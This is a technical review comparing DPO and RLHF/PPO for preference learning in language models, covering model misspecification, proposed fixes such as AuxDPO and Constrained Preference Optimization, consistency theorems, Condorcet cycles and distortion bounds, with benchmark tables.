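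Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of people prefer the middling response to the worst one, and only a positive θ predicts that majority. If most of the comparisons are between those two responses, DPO yields a positive θ, which makes the best response less likely. The table shows the calculation for β = 1.

| Policy | Best | Middling | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
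| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, middling–worst ten times as common as each other pair | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the third row, DPO leaves the policy worse than it started, even with a perfect optimizer and unlimited data that follows the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF can't do this if its reward model is accurate, because it can always keep the starting policy at zero KL penalty. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO starts making the policy worse when middling–worst comparisons outnumber each of them by about 3.6 to 1.

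If the pairs were drawn from the starting policy, all three would be equally common and DPO would improve on that policy, although by less than half as much as RLHF. But developers often build pairs in other ways, as the Olmo 3 team did with its large and tiny models, so there is no reason to expect such favorable counts. A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and we can't infer from this example how large the effect is in a network with billions.

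### A correction, and whether its theory explains its results

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which uses the fact that many different rewards lead to the same RLHF update close to the starting policy. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of the best and middling responses doesn't change the update to first order, because θ can only shift probability from one to the other.

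AuxDPO gives every response in the dataset an extra trainable number δ and adds it to the implied reward:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

AuxDPO restricts these offsets to combinations that would leave the RLHF update unchanged. The offsets can then absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, and θ fits the rest. In the example, an offset of 1.5 on both good responses leaves rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, which the policy can match exactly with θ = −0.5, whatever the counts are. The expected reward is 1.20, still well below RLHF's 1.42. This shortfall is possible because the proof that AuxDPO finds the RLHF policy holds only in the limit of large β.

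The researchers tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions and tested on held-out ones, AuxDPO's lead over DPO was smaller, at 52.0% to 46.6%. AuxDPO also beat two other DPO variants, IPO and DPOP, in nearly every comparison.

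These are big improvements, but it's doubtful that the theory explains them. The restriction on the offsets is one equation for every trainable parameter. With billions of equations and something like a hundred thousand offsets, the only solution is normally to set every offset to zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation avoids this by enforcing the restriction loosely, one batch at a time, and by stopping the offsets from shrinking to zero. So the gains at full size may come from some other effect of having adjustable margins.

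The runs with fewer trainable parameters are better evidence for the theory. When Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer, or a small adapter inside it, AuxDPO had a large lead over DPO, as one would expect if limited capacity were the problem. They didn't compare any of these language models with RLHF, so it is unknown whether AuxDPO approaches the RLHF policy in practice.

### Which method wins in each case

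*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers limits on both the reward model and the policy. It scores each method by the true reward its policy earns, minus the usual β-weighted KL penalty. Each method returns the best available policy for its own fitted reward, which is the reward model for RLHF and the reward implied by the policy for DPO. Which method scores higher therefore depends on which fitted reward leads to the better policy.

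With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the results are as follows.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Tie | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win |

A three-response example establishes both of the "sometimes better" entries. Two responses are equally good, with reward 1, and the third has reward 0. The restricted class forces the third response's score to be the average of the other two. First, suppose the restriction applies to the policy. The comparisons favor neither good response over the other, so DPO gives them equal scores, and the third response gets the same score. The policy therefore gives each response, including the bad one, a third of the time, at any β. RLHF uses the true reward to find the best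 policy in the class. At β = 0.1, that policy gives one of the two good responses almost every time.

When the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, the reward model learns the same score for all three responses, so RLHF leaves the policy at its uniform starting point. DPO reaches the true optimum, which at β = 0.1 splits nearly all the probability between the two good answers.

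Shi and colleagues also compare RLHF and DPO when neither class is adequate. If the two classes can express exactly the same rewards, both methods fit the same reward and perform equally well. If one class contains the other, either method can do better, but the results show only that examples of each outcome exist, and some of the examples are odd. In one, the reward model can express only a single reward, which ranks one of the two best responses last. RLHF still does better because this wrong reward happens to push the policy toward the other good response, while DPO's policy stays uniform.

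They also consider online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy during training and obtains preference labels for them. This can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the two classes are equally limited. But it doesn't help in the example with the restricted policy, because a uniform policy generates every pair equally often, and the uniform policy already minimises the loss on that mixture of pairs.

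To test the table, they compared RLHF and online DPO on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using a dataset of safety-related prompts and three seeds per setting. A separate harmlessness model served as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the true reward and a weak policy, and online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. The results agree well with the theory, but they don't show which cell of the table an ordinary training run falls into, because the experimenters imposed the restrictions.

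### Does DPO need the optimum to favour the preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence needs another condition, even for an unrestricted policy. The RLHF optimum must itself give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. From the odds formula, this means

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta} > 0$$

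Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds for every pair in the dataset. When the condition fails, they argue, RLHF allows a policy that favours the rejected response, while DPO keeps training the policy toward the preferred one.

The "only if" half is wrong for the loss that DPO's derivation uses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO works whichever response the optimum favours. In their proof, they start from the RLHF optimum, shift a little probability from the loser to the winner, and conclude that this lowers the DPO loss. However, they count only votes for the winner. Under the Bradley–Terry model, some people vote for the loser, and the shift increases the loss on their votes.

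In the earlier case, 60% of people prefer *a* to *b*, the reference odds are 1:100, and β = 0.1. The RLHF optimum gives *a* 37%, counting only *a* and *b*, so the condition fails. Moving the policy to 50% lowers the loss on votes for *a* from 0.511 to 0.489, which is the effect in the proof, but it slightly raises the loss over all votes, from 0.6730 to 0.6734. DPO's loss is still lowest at 37%, the same policy as the RLHF optimum.

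In a real dataset with one vote per pair, there may be no opposing votes, in which case DPO will keep widening the gap. But this happens whether or not the condition holds, and a flexible reward model fitted to the same votes has the same problem.

Yang and colleagues' measurement is more useful than the theorem. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a dataset built from UltraFeedback prompts. For those pairs, the policy that RLHF is supposed to find would give the rejected response at least as much probability as the chosen one. This is the minority-answer problem that Ethayarajh and colleagues raised for DPO.

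The exact figure depends on the scale of the reward. The average reward term in the inequality was only 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means a reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to a 50.5% preference, and people's preferences in curated pairs are probably much stronger. Many pairs would still violate the inequality at a more realistic scale, because the reference term had a standard deviation of 46.7. If that term is roughly normally distributed, more than a quarter of pairs would violate it even with a 90% preference on every pair.

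### Constrained Preference Optimization

To enforce their condition, Yang and colleagues add a bonus to the RLHF objective for favouring the preferred response. The resulting method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), is DPO with a margin subtracted inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big), \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

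Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes the optimal policy favour the preferred response in every pair. Their baselines include Contrastive Preference Optimization, an older method also abbreviated CPO.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method and report two automated benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard, which uses difficult user queries.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
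|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| Contrastive Preference Optimization | 16.0 | 26.6 |
| DPO | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 25.9 | 30.0 |
| Constrained Preference Optimization | 26.6 | 32.6 |

CPO's 3.7-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is larger than the reported 90% intervals, which are about two points either side. Its leads on AlpacaEval 2 are small. CPO did much better than DPO when the reference model was first damaged by training it on rejected responses. Starting from three such reference models, and scored by a newer judge, CPO got between 24 and 28 on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO got between 15 and 17.

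There are two reasons to doubt that the proof explains these scores. First, the formula for the margin is unusable as written. A 100-token response whose tokens average 50% probability has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so at the recommended γ = 0.25 the margin would be above $10^{29}$. The experiments presumably used some rescaled version, to which the theorem doesn't directly apply. Second, Yang and colleagues ran a control in which they took ordinary DPO and replaced every negative reference log-odds with zero, which directly removes the fault they identify. The control scored 23.9 on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.0 for CPO under the same judge. If the violated condition were the main problem, this repair should have recovered much more of the difference.

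### Experiments comparing PPO with DPO

DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. Two studies in 2024 examined what developers give up by choosing it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu, Fu and colleagues, compared the two methods on Llama models, using a safety dataset and APPS, a set of programming problems. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper found that DPO can settle on biased solutions that exploit responses outside the training data, and that an iterative version may do better. PPO consistently beat DPO once Xu and colleagues normalised its advantage estimates, used large batches and gradually updated the reference model. These adjustments are a reason for caution about any comparison in which PPO loses, since the PPO run may have been badly tuned.

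Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader, well-controlled comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and trained it with each method on the same preference pairs, capped at 60,908. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
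| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points. The choice of dataset mattered far more. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with a poor dataset would gain much more from a better one than from switching to PPO.

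The gap between PPO and DPO also varied by skill. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's fell only to 79.4. Averaged over the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind on safety. The truthfulness gap also varied by dataset, with PPO trailing by 8 points on Nectar but leading on UltraFeedback. The coding lead is the most dependable because it appeared with every dataset.

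More recent results don't show a clear winner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight categories, including maths, coding and writing. PPO scored 4.94 and DPO 4.70 on SmolLM-3B, 6.23 and 6.45 on Llama-3.2-3B, and 7.37 and 7.39 on a third model. These runs are weak evidence that the methods are equal, because neither changed any model's score by more than 0.14 points, which left little room for a difference between them to show. Shi and colleagues (2026) found a winner in each setting they tested, but they chose the settings to produce one.

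### Limited model classes as an explanation

If misspecification causes the gap, its size should depend on the relative strength of the reward model and the policy. In Ivison and colleagues' main comparison, both started from the same 13-billion-parameter model. To the extent that the two could express the same rewards, Shi and colleagues' theory predicts equal performance, and the 0.7-point gap is close to a tie.

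Ivison and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the combination in which the theory most favours RLHF. The larger reward model was clearly better at choosing among responses. When it picked the best of 16 samples from the starting model, the average score on benchmarks that require long answers rose by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller reward model. But the policy trained with it using PPO scored 62.8 overall, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained with the smaller one. The improvement was concentrated in grade-school maths, where accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark rose from 53% to 58%.

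Training the smaller reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its benchmark score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy scored slightly worse, at 61.6. Better reward models evidently don't lead to better policies as directly as they would under the perfect optimization that the theory assumes.

The policy class probably doesn't constrain the fit to the training pairs much, because a network with 13 billion parameters can probably fit any set of 60,000 comparisons. The misspecification results concern unlimited data over all responses, where limited capacity does constrain the fit. With finite data, it matters more how a network generalises from the pairs it has fitted to responses it hasn't trained on, and the projection argument doesn't describe that.

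### Online data as an explanation

PPO trains on responses that the policy has just produced, while DPO trains on a fixed set. PPO can therefore correct the policy's current mistakes, including responses unlike anything in the dataset. This explanation fits Xu and colleagues' findings about DPO on out-of-data responses and about iterative DPO. Ivison and colleagues observed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems without being shown how, a behaviour that might be harder to learn from a fixed set of responses.

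Sampling new responses provides no new information about what people prefer, because the reward model that scores them learned from the same comparisons that DPO uses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO give equally good policies when the reward and policy classes match. Fitting a reward model first can only lose information about preferences, so if RLHF still produces a better policy, something else must make up for the loss.

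This objection also applies to the theorem in which online DPO beats both alternatives, because the theorem assumes that online DPO gets fresh labels from the true preferences. In practice, a developer would have to pay for those labels or get them from a reward model. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Shi and colleagues point to an experiment by Swamy and colleagues on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, in which online DPO did very little better than offline DPO.

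### Are rewards easier to learn than policies?

Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. If so, a reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly.

Shi and colleagues show where the extra complexity comes from. A reward model reads a finished response, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time and has to anticipate what will follow. For a token that doesn't end the response, the value that the optimal policy uses is

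$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{q^*(s \mid x,\, y_{\le t})/\beta}\big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $y_t$, $y_{\le t}$ includes that token, and $s$ is the token after $y_t$. For the token that ends the response, $q^*$ equals the reward. For earlier tokens, it is an average over possible next tokens, weighted by the reference policy, so it depends on both the reward and everything the reference policy might write next. The token probabilities may therefore need to depend on many features even when the reward depends on only a few simple ones.

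They prove this for responses of two tokens. The first token has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that uses this sparsity can achieve an error of order $k \log d / n$, while no estimator of the DPO policy can do better than order $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough.

This theorem has limited practical significance. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, and ignoring the unknown constants, that makes the reward model's error bound smaller by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.9. Achieving this bound also requires a strict limit on the number of active features, which generally means searching an enormous number of subsets. The theorem's efficient alternative has an error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. DPO's lower bound applies only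 when $n$ is at least about $d^2$ (some 17 million comparisons in this case), and with that many comparisons the efficient method's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. Developers also normally fit reward models by plain maximum likelihood, without imposing sparsity.

The experiments support the hypothesis more directly. Shi and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 model once as a reward model and once with DPO, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The reward model learned preferences better, and its advantage grew as they reduced the data. They also cite Razin and colleagues, who found that explicit reward models learned rewards better than DPO did in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

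Of the three explanations, this one fits the existing evidence best, though not by a wide margin. It explains why a reward model could help even when it starts from the same network and uses the same labels as DPO. It also fits PPO's consistent lead on coding, since checking a program is often easier than writing one. It overlaps with the first explanation, because a policy that needs more capacity than a reward model will run out of it sooner. But it doesn't explain why Ivison and colleagues' much better reward models improved the final policies by only 0.6 points. If learning the reward were the main obstacle, the gain should have been larger.

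## What happens when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model?

The results on restricted policies and reward models assumed that some reward function explains people's choices. There may be no such function, even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups each have a fixed ranking of three responses. The first group's ranking is *a* > *b* > *c*, the second's is *b* > *c* > *a*, and the third's is *c* > *a* > *b*. Two-thirds of people then prefer *a* to *b*, two-thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two-thirds prefer *c* to *a*, which is called a Condorcet cycle. To reproduce it, a reward function would have to score *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*, which is impossible.

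### What a consistency theorem guarantees

A natural goal is to predict people's choices correctly as often as possible. Gradient methods can't optimise this accuracy directly, because it jumps whenever a prediction flips from wrong to right, so DPO minimises the smooth logistic loss instead. A loss is Fisher consistent if, with unlimited data, every function that minimises it also maximises accuracy. Calibration is the quantitative version, which limits how far accuracy can fall below its maximum when the loss is close to its minimum.

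The bound by Wills and colleagues uses a measure they call contextual preference accuracy. It treats DPO as predicting that people prefer the response with the higher ratio of policy probability to reference probability. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y$ to $y'$, predicting $y$ scores $p$, predicting $y'$ scores $1-p$, and a tie scores one half. The accuracy is the average score over all pairs, so if every pair splits people 60 to 40, even the best predictor scores only 0.6.

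Fisher consistency holds because, for each pair, the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted log-odds equal $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is positive exactly when the majority prefers $y$. For calibration, suppose the model predicts a share $q$ on the wrong side of one half. This lowers accuracy on the pair by $|2p-1|$, which is at most $2|p-q|$. The excess loss on the pair is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, and Pinsker's inequality gives $|p-q| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)/2}$. Averaging over pairs gives the bound of √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 allows an accuracy shortfall of up to 0.2.

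That shortfall can occur. If 60% of people prefer $y$ in every pair and the model always predicts that 49.9% do, its excess loss is only about 0.02, but its accuracy is 0.4 instead of 0.6. The logistic loss barely penalises a prediction for being just on the wrong side of a tie.

Wills and colleagues also caution that this accuracy doesn't measure the quality of responses. If the reference odds of the better response are 1:100 and training raises them to 1:50, the pair counts as correct, even though the policy still produces the worse response 50 times as often. A pair can count as correct even when both responses become less probable.

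### Triangle-curl

DPO and ordinary reward models can predict log-odds only as differences of scores, which always cancel around a triangle:

$$[s(a) - s(b)] + [s(b) - s(c)] + [s(c) - s(a)] = 0$$

Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the true log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ for a given prompt. The curl of three responses is $f^*(a,b) + f^*(b,c) + f^*(c,a)$. Triangle-curl, written $\mathcal{I}(f^*)$, is the average squared curl over randomly drawn prompts and triples of responses. Wills and colleagues prove that triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model.

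In the cycle above, each of the three log-odds is log 2, so the curl is 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. Preferences can also have a nonzero curl without being cyclic. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *a* over *c*. Then 73% of people prefer the first option in each pair, so the order is clearly *a*, *b*, *c*, but the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The Bradley–Terry model would require log-odds of 2 for *a* over *c*, which means 88% of people would prefer *a*.

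The table compares the true shares with the best possible Bradley–Terry fit, if all three pairs are equally common.

| Share preferring | Cycle, true | Cycle, best fit | Ordering, true | Ordering, best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* to *b* | 67% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| *b* to *c* | 67% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| *a* to *c* | 33% | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| Excess loss | – | 0.057 | – | 0.011 |

These are the best fits among all possible scores, so a larger network cannot improve on them. Whatever the scores are, the errors in the three log-odds must add up to the curl. More generally, for a common type of network, the smallest achievable excess loss is at most $\mathcal{I}(f^*)/24$ plus a term that shrinks toward zero as the network gets deeper and wider. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to $\mathcal{I}(f^*)$, but only for networks with capped scores and for preference probabilities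 that stay away from 0% and 100%.

The cycle also shows that Fisher consistency can fail if we allow only differences of scores. Giving all three responses the same score minimises the loss and has an accuracy of 50%. Ranking them *a*, *b*, *c* has a higher loss but gets two of the three majorities right, for an accuracy of 56%. In the other example, the best fit gets every majority right, although its excess loss of 0.011 would allow a shortfall in accuracy of 15 percentage points.

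### Consistency within a limited model class

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) uses H-consistency, which compares a model with the best model in the same class $\mathcal{H}$, such as networks with a given architecture, instead of the best possible function. A useful guarantee of this kind would ensure that the excess ranking error goes to zero as the excess loss does.

Mohri and Zhong prove that no such guarantee exists for DPO's loss if the class of models meets three conditions. The class must include a model that scores every response equally, and it must be able to rank any single pair correctly. The third condition, which they call equicontinuity, is that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some pair of responses has scores that differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every model in the class. They give near-synonymous responses as an example.

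In the proof, all the data is on one such pair, and everyone prefers the same response. A model that scores everything equally counts as wrong under the paper's tie-breaking rule, so its ranking error is 100%. No model in the class can separate the pair by more than $\varepsilon$, so the tied model's loss is within about $\beta\varepsilon/2$ of the best in the class. This is consistent with the calibration bound, which measures excess loss against all functions. The tied model's excess loss is then 0.69, large enough for the bound to permit any ranking error.

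Mohri and Zhong conclude that minimising the DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the ranking error falls. This is true of their worst case, but that case needs data concentrated on pairs that the model can barely tell apart, where a wrong ranking usually matters least. The result also assumes equicontinuity, and it's doubtful that large networks satisfy it. If a model class lets us multiply the scores by any constant, it can widely separate every pair that it can rank. Mohri and Zhong use this scaling to prove that DPO is consistent on a finite set of pairs with unanimous, non-contradictory labels, so no class can satisfy the assumptions of both results. The negative result may be more relevant to brief fine-tuning of a small adapter, which limits how far scores can move.

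Their remedy is a margin. If every model in the class separates every pair of responses by at least $\gamma$, and some models separate each pair by exactly $\gamma$ in either direction, then for DPO

$$\text{excess ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta\gamma} \times \text{excess loss}$$

This version leaves out correction terms that vanish when one model can be optimal on all pairs at once. At β = 0.1, an excess loss of 0.02 allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points with a margin of 1, and 2 points with a margin of 10. But to meet the larger margin, the policy would have to change the relative odds of every pair by a factor of at least 22,000, and it could never predict a preference between 27% and 73%, such as a 60/40 split.

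Continuous networks generally can't meet the condition. If a network scores one response higher for some prompts and the other higher for others, the score gap has to pass through zero somewhere in between. Mohri and Zhong therefore move the margin into the loss, as SimPO does, and obtain a weaker guarantee with an extra error term. That term is large when people disagree. With a 60% majority on every pair, it is at least 0.4 for any margin and any convex loss, but the largest possible shortfall in accuracy is only 0.2, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The same is true whenever all majorities are below two-thirds.

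The proposed method, Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO), uses a larger margin for pairs that differ more in meaning. The experiments used Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B trained on Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k, with five runs per method, and measured how often each model ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, dissimilar | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
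| UltraFeedback, similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, dissimilar | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

An automated judge also preferred the SA-DPO model's responses over the DPO model's in 58.5% of comparisons. The gains are consistent but mostly small, and one of the controlled experiments undermines Mohri and Zhong's explanation for them. On 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. Mohri and Zhong say SA-DPO succeeds because it relaxes the margin for synonyms, so the model doesn't have to invent differences between them. But standard DPO has no margin to relax, and SA-DPO ended up with a much larger score gap on these pairs (about 6.3, compared with 1.7).

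### How far do real preferences depart from the model?

Estimating curl requires knowing the share of people who prefer each option in all three pairs of a triple. The usual single votes and majority verdicts can't provide this. Wills and colleagues ran no experiments and leave estimators of triangle-curl to future work.

A dataset can also fit the Bradley–Terry model for reasons that have nothing to do with people's preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider data in which the chosen response comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. The odds that $y$ is the chosen one, given that the pair is $y$ and $y'$, are

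$$\frac{p_+(y \mid x)\,p_-(y' \mid x)}{p_+(y' \mid x)\,p_-(y \mid x)}$$

If chosen responses are drawn from a distribution $p_+$ and rejected ones independently from $p_-$, the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with the reward $\log(p_+/p_-)$. The recipe that Lambert attributes to the Olmo 3 developers, which takes chosen responses from a large model and rejected ones from a tiny model, should fit exactly if the two models generate their responses independently, but the reward would measure how much more likely the large model is to write a response than the tiny one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for pairs in which someone edited the rejected response to make the chosen one, because the two are then not independent.

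*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) provides some evidence from human preferences. It uses ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, both converted into pairwise preferences, and MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of chatbot dialogues. The paper splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features too coarse to distinguish some responses. The agreement cost is the remaining error, which arises because no single score reproduces the preferences between the responses that the features do distinguish.

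As the features became finer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, both for explicit reward models and for DPO. This suggests that the pooled preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. It's harder to say by how much, because shares estimated from a limited number of people will rarely fit the model exactly, even if the whole population's shares do.

Dong and colleagues also found that the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they argue that richer features can make a reward model worse. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, adding features can't raise the minimum loss, because an unrestricted reward model can leave them unused. In the two-thirds cycle, for example, coarse and fine features both lead to a 50% prediction for every pair and the same total loss, split differently between its two parts. The rise in loss at high detail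 must therefore come from something else, such as restrictions on the reward or imperfect fitting.

Dong and colleagues cite *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) for a proof that a Condorcet cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Any such probability depends on an assumed distribution of preferences, so theory alone doesn't show how common cycles are. Annotators who mostly agree will produce fewer cycles than annotators with unrelated tastes.

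### What pooling hides about average utility

Even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit can mislead when people disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user has a private utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every response. Each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(y) - u(y')))$. The parameter $k$ measures how decisively users choose and is unrelated to the KL penalty β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

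In their construction with $k = 5$, about 20% of users have utility 1 for *a* and 0 for everything else. The other 80% have utility 0 for *a* and 0.1 for everything else. When *a* competes with any other response, nearly all of the 20% choose it, while the 80% prefer the alternative only slightly, so the votes split 50/50. All other pairs also split 50/50, because everyone is indifferent between them. The pooled preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with equal rewards and zero curl, but the average utility is 0.20 for *a* and 0.08 for every other response.

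With one comparison per user, no method can identify *a* from such data, however many users there are. Gölz and colleagues use this to prove a minimum distortion for every method when there are many possible responses:

$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is provably at most $D(k)^2$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis because the policy is unrestricted.

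| $k$ | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Minimum distortion for any method | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |

Noisier choices reduce the distortion because a user with only a slight preference will often pick the response they like less, so the vote shares reflect how strongly people feel. If users always picked the response they preferred, their votes would show only how they rank the responses.

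A KL constraint can make RLHF much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in $k$. With $k = 5$ again, suppose the utilities of three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, are 0.2, 0 and 1 for 97% of users, and 0, 1 and 0 for the other 3%. Then 71% of people choose *a* over *b*. But if 99% of the responses sampled for labelling are *c*, almost all the comparisons involving *a* or *b* are against *c*. In those comparisons, *b* wins 3.6% of the time and *a* wins 3.2%, because a few users strongly prefer *b*. The reward model therefore ranks *b* above *a*. If the reference policy almost never produces *c*, the KL constraint keeps *c* rare, and RLHF shifts probability to *b*, which has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for *a*.

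This failure occurs only when the labelled responses differ greatly from those the reference policy produces. Developers often take pairs from other models, but a 99% imbalance is extreme. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the KL-constrained case can be when the two distributions match. They also show that Nash learning, a game-theoretic method, achieves the minimum distortion $D(k)$ with or without a KL constraint.

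Part of the remaining loss comes from serving everyone the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, and extend the guarantee to every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which ignores groups. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best single policy for that group would have given its members 28% more utility, a noticeable loss but much smaller than the worst cases in the theory.

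### When a misspecified model still ranks well

A reward model can rank responses correctly without accurate probabilities, as the example with log-odds of 1 shows. When both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score, which is the average share of comparisons that a response wins. The ranking is therefore right if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response also does at least as well against every other response. Its Borda score is then higher, no matter how often each response appears in the data. The example with log-odds of 1 satisfies this condition. The 97/3 population violates it, because *a* beats *b* but does worse than *b* against *c*.

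Pukdee and colleagues simulated the favourable case. They generated comparisons from a Bradley–Terry model of 16 items with known scores. They then altered the preferences so that no score could reproduce them, and trained a small network on each version. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as accurate for the altered preferences as for the original ones (a typical error of 0.07 versus 0.10), but the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the original preferences. The researchers designed the alteration to leave the best-fitting scores unchanged, so the simulation can't show how often real violations are this harmless.

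Dong and colleagues cite another defence, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), which proves that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Many real datasets meet that condition, but it concerns the recorded labels, and one evaluator's label may not match what most people would choose.

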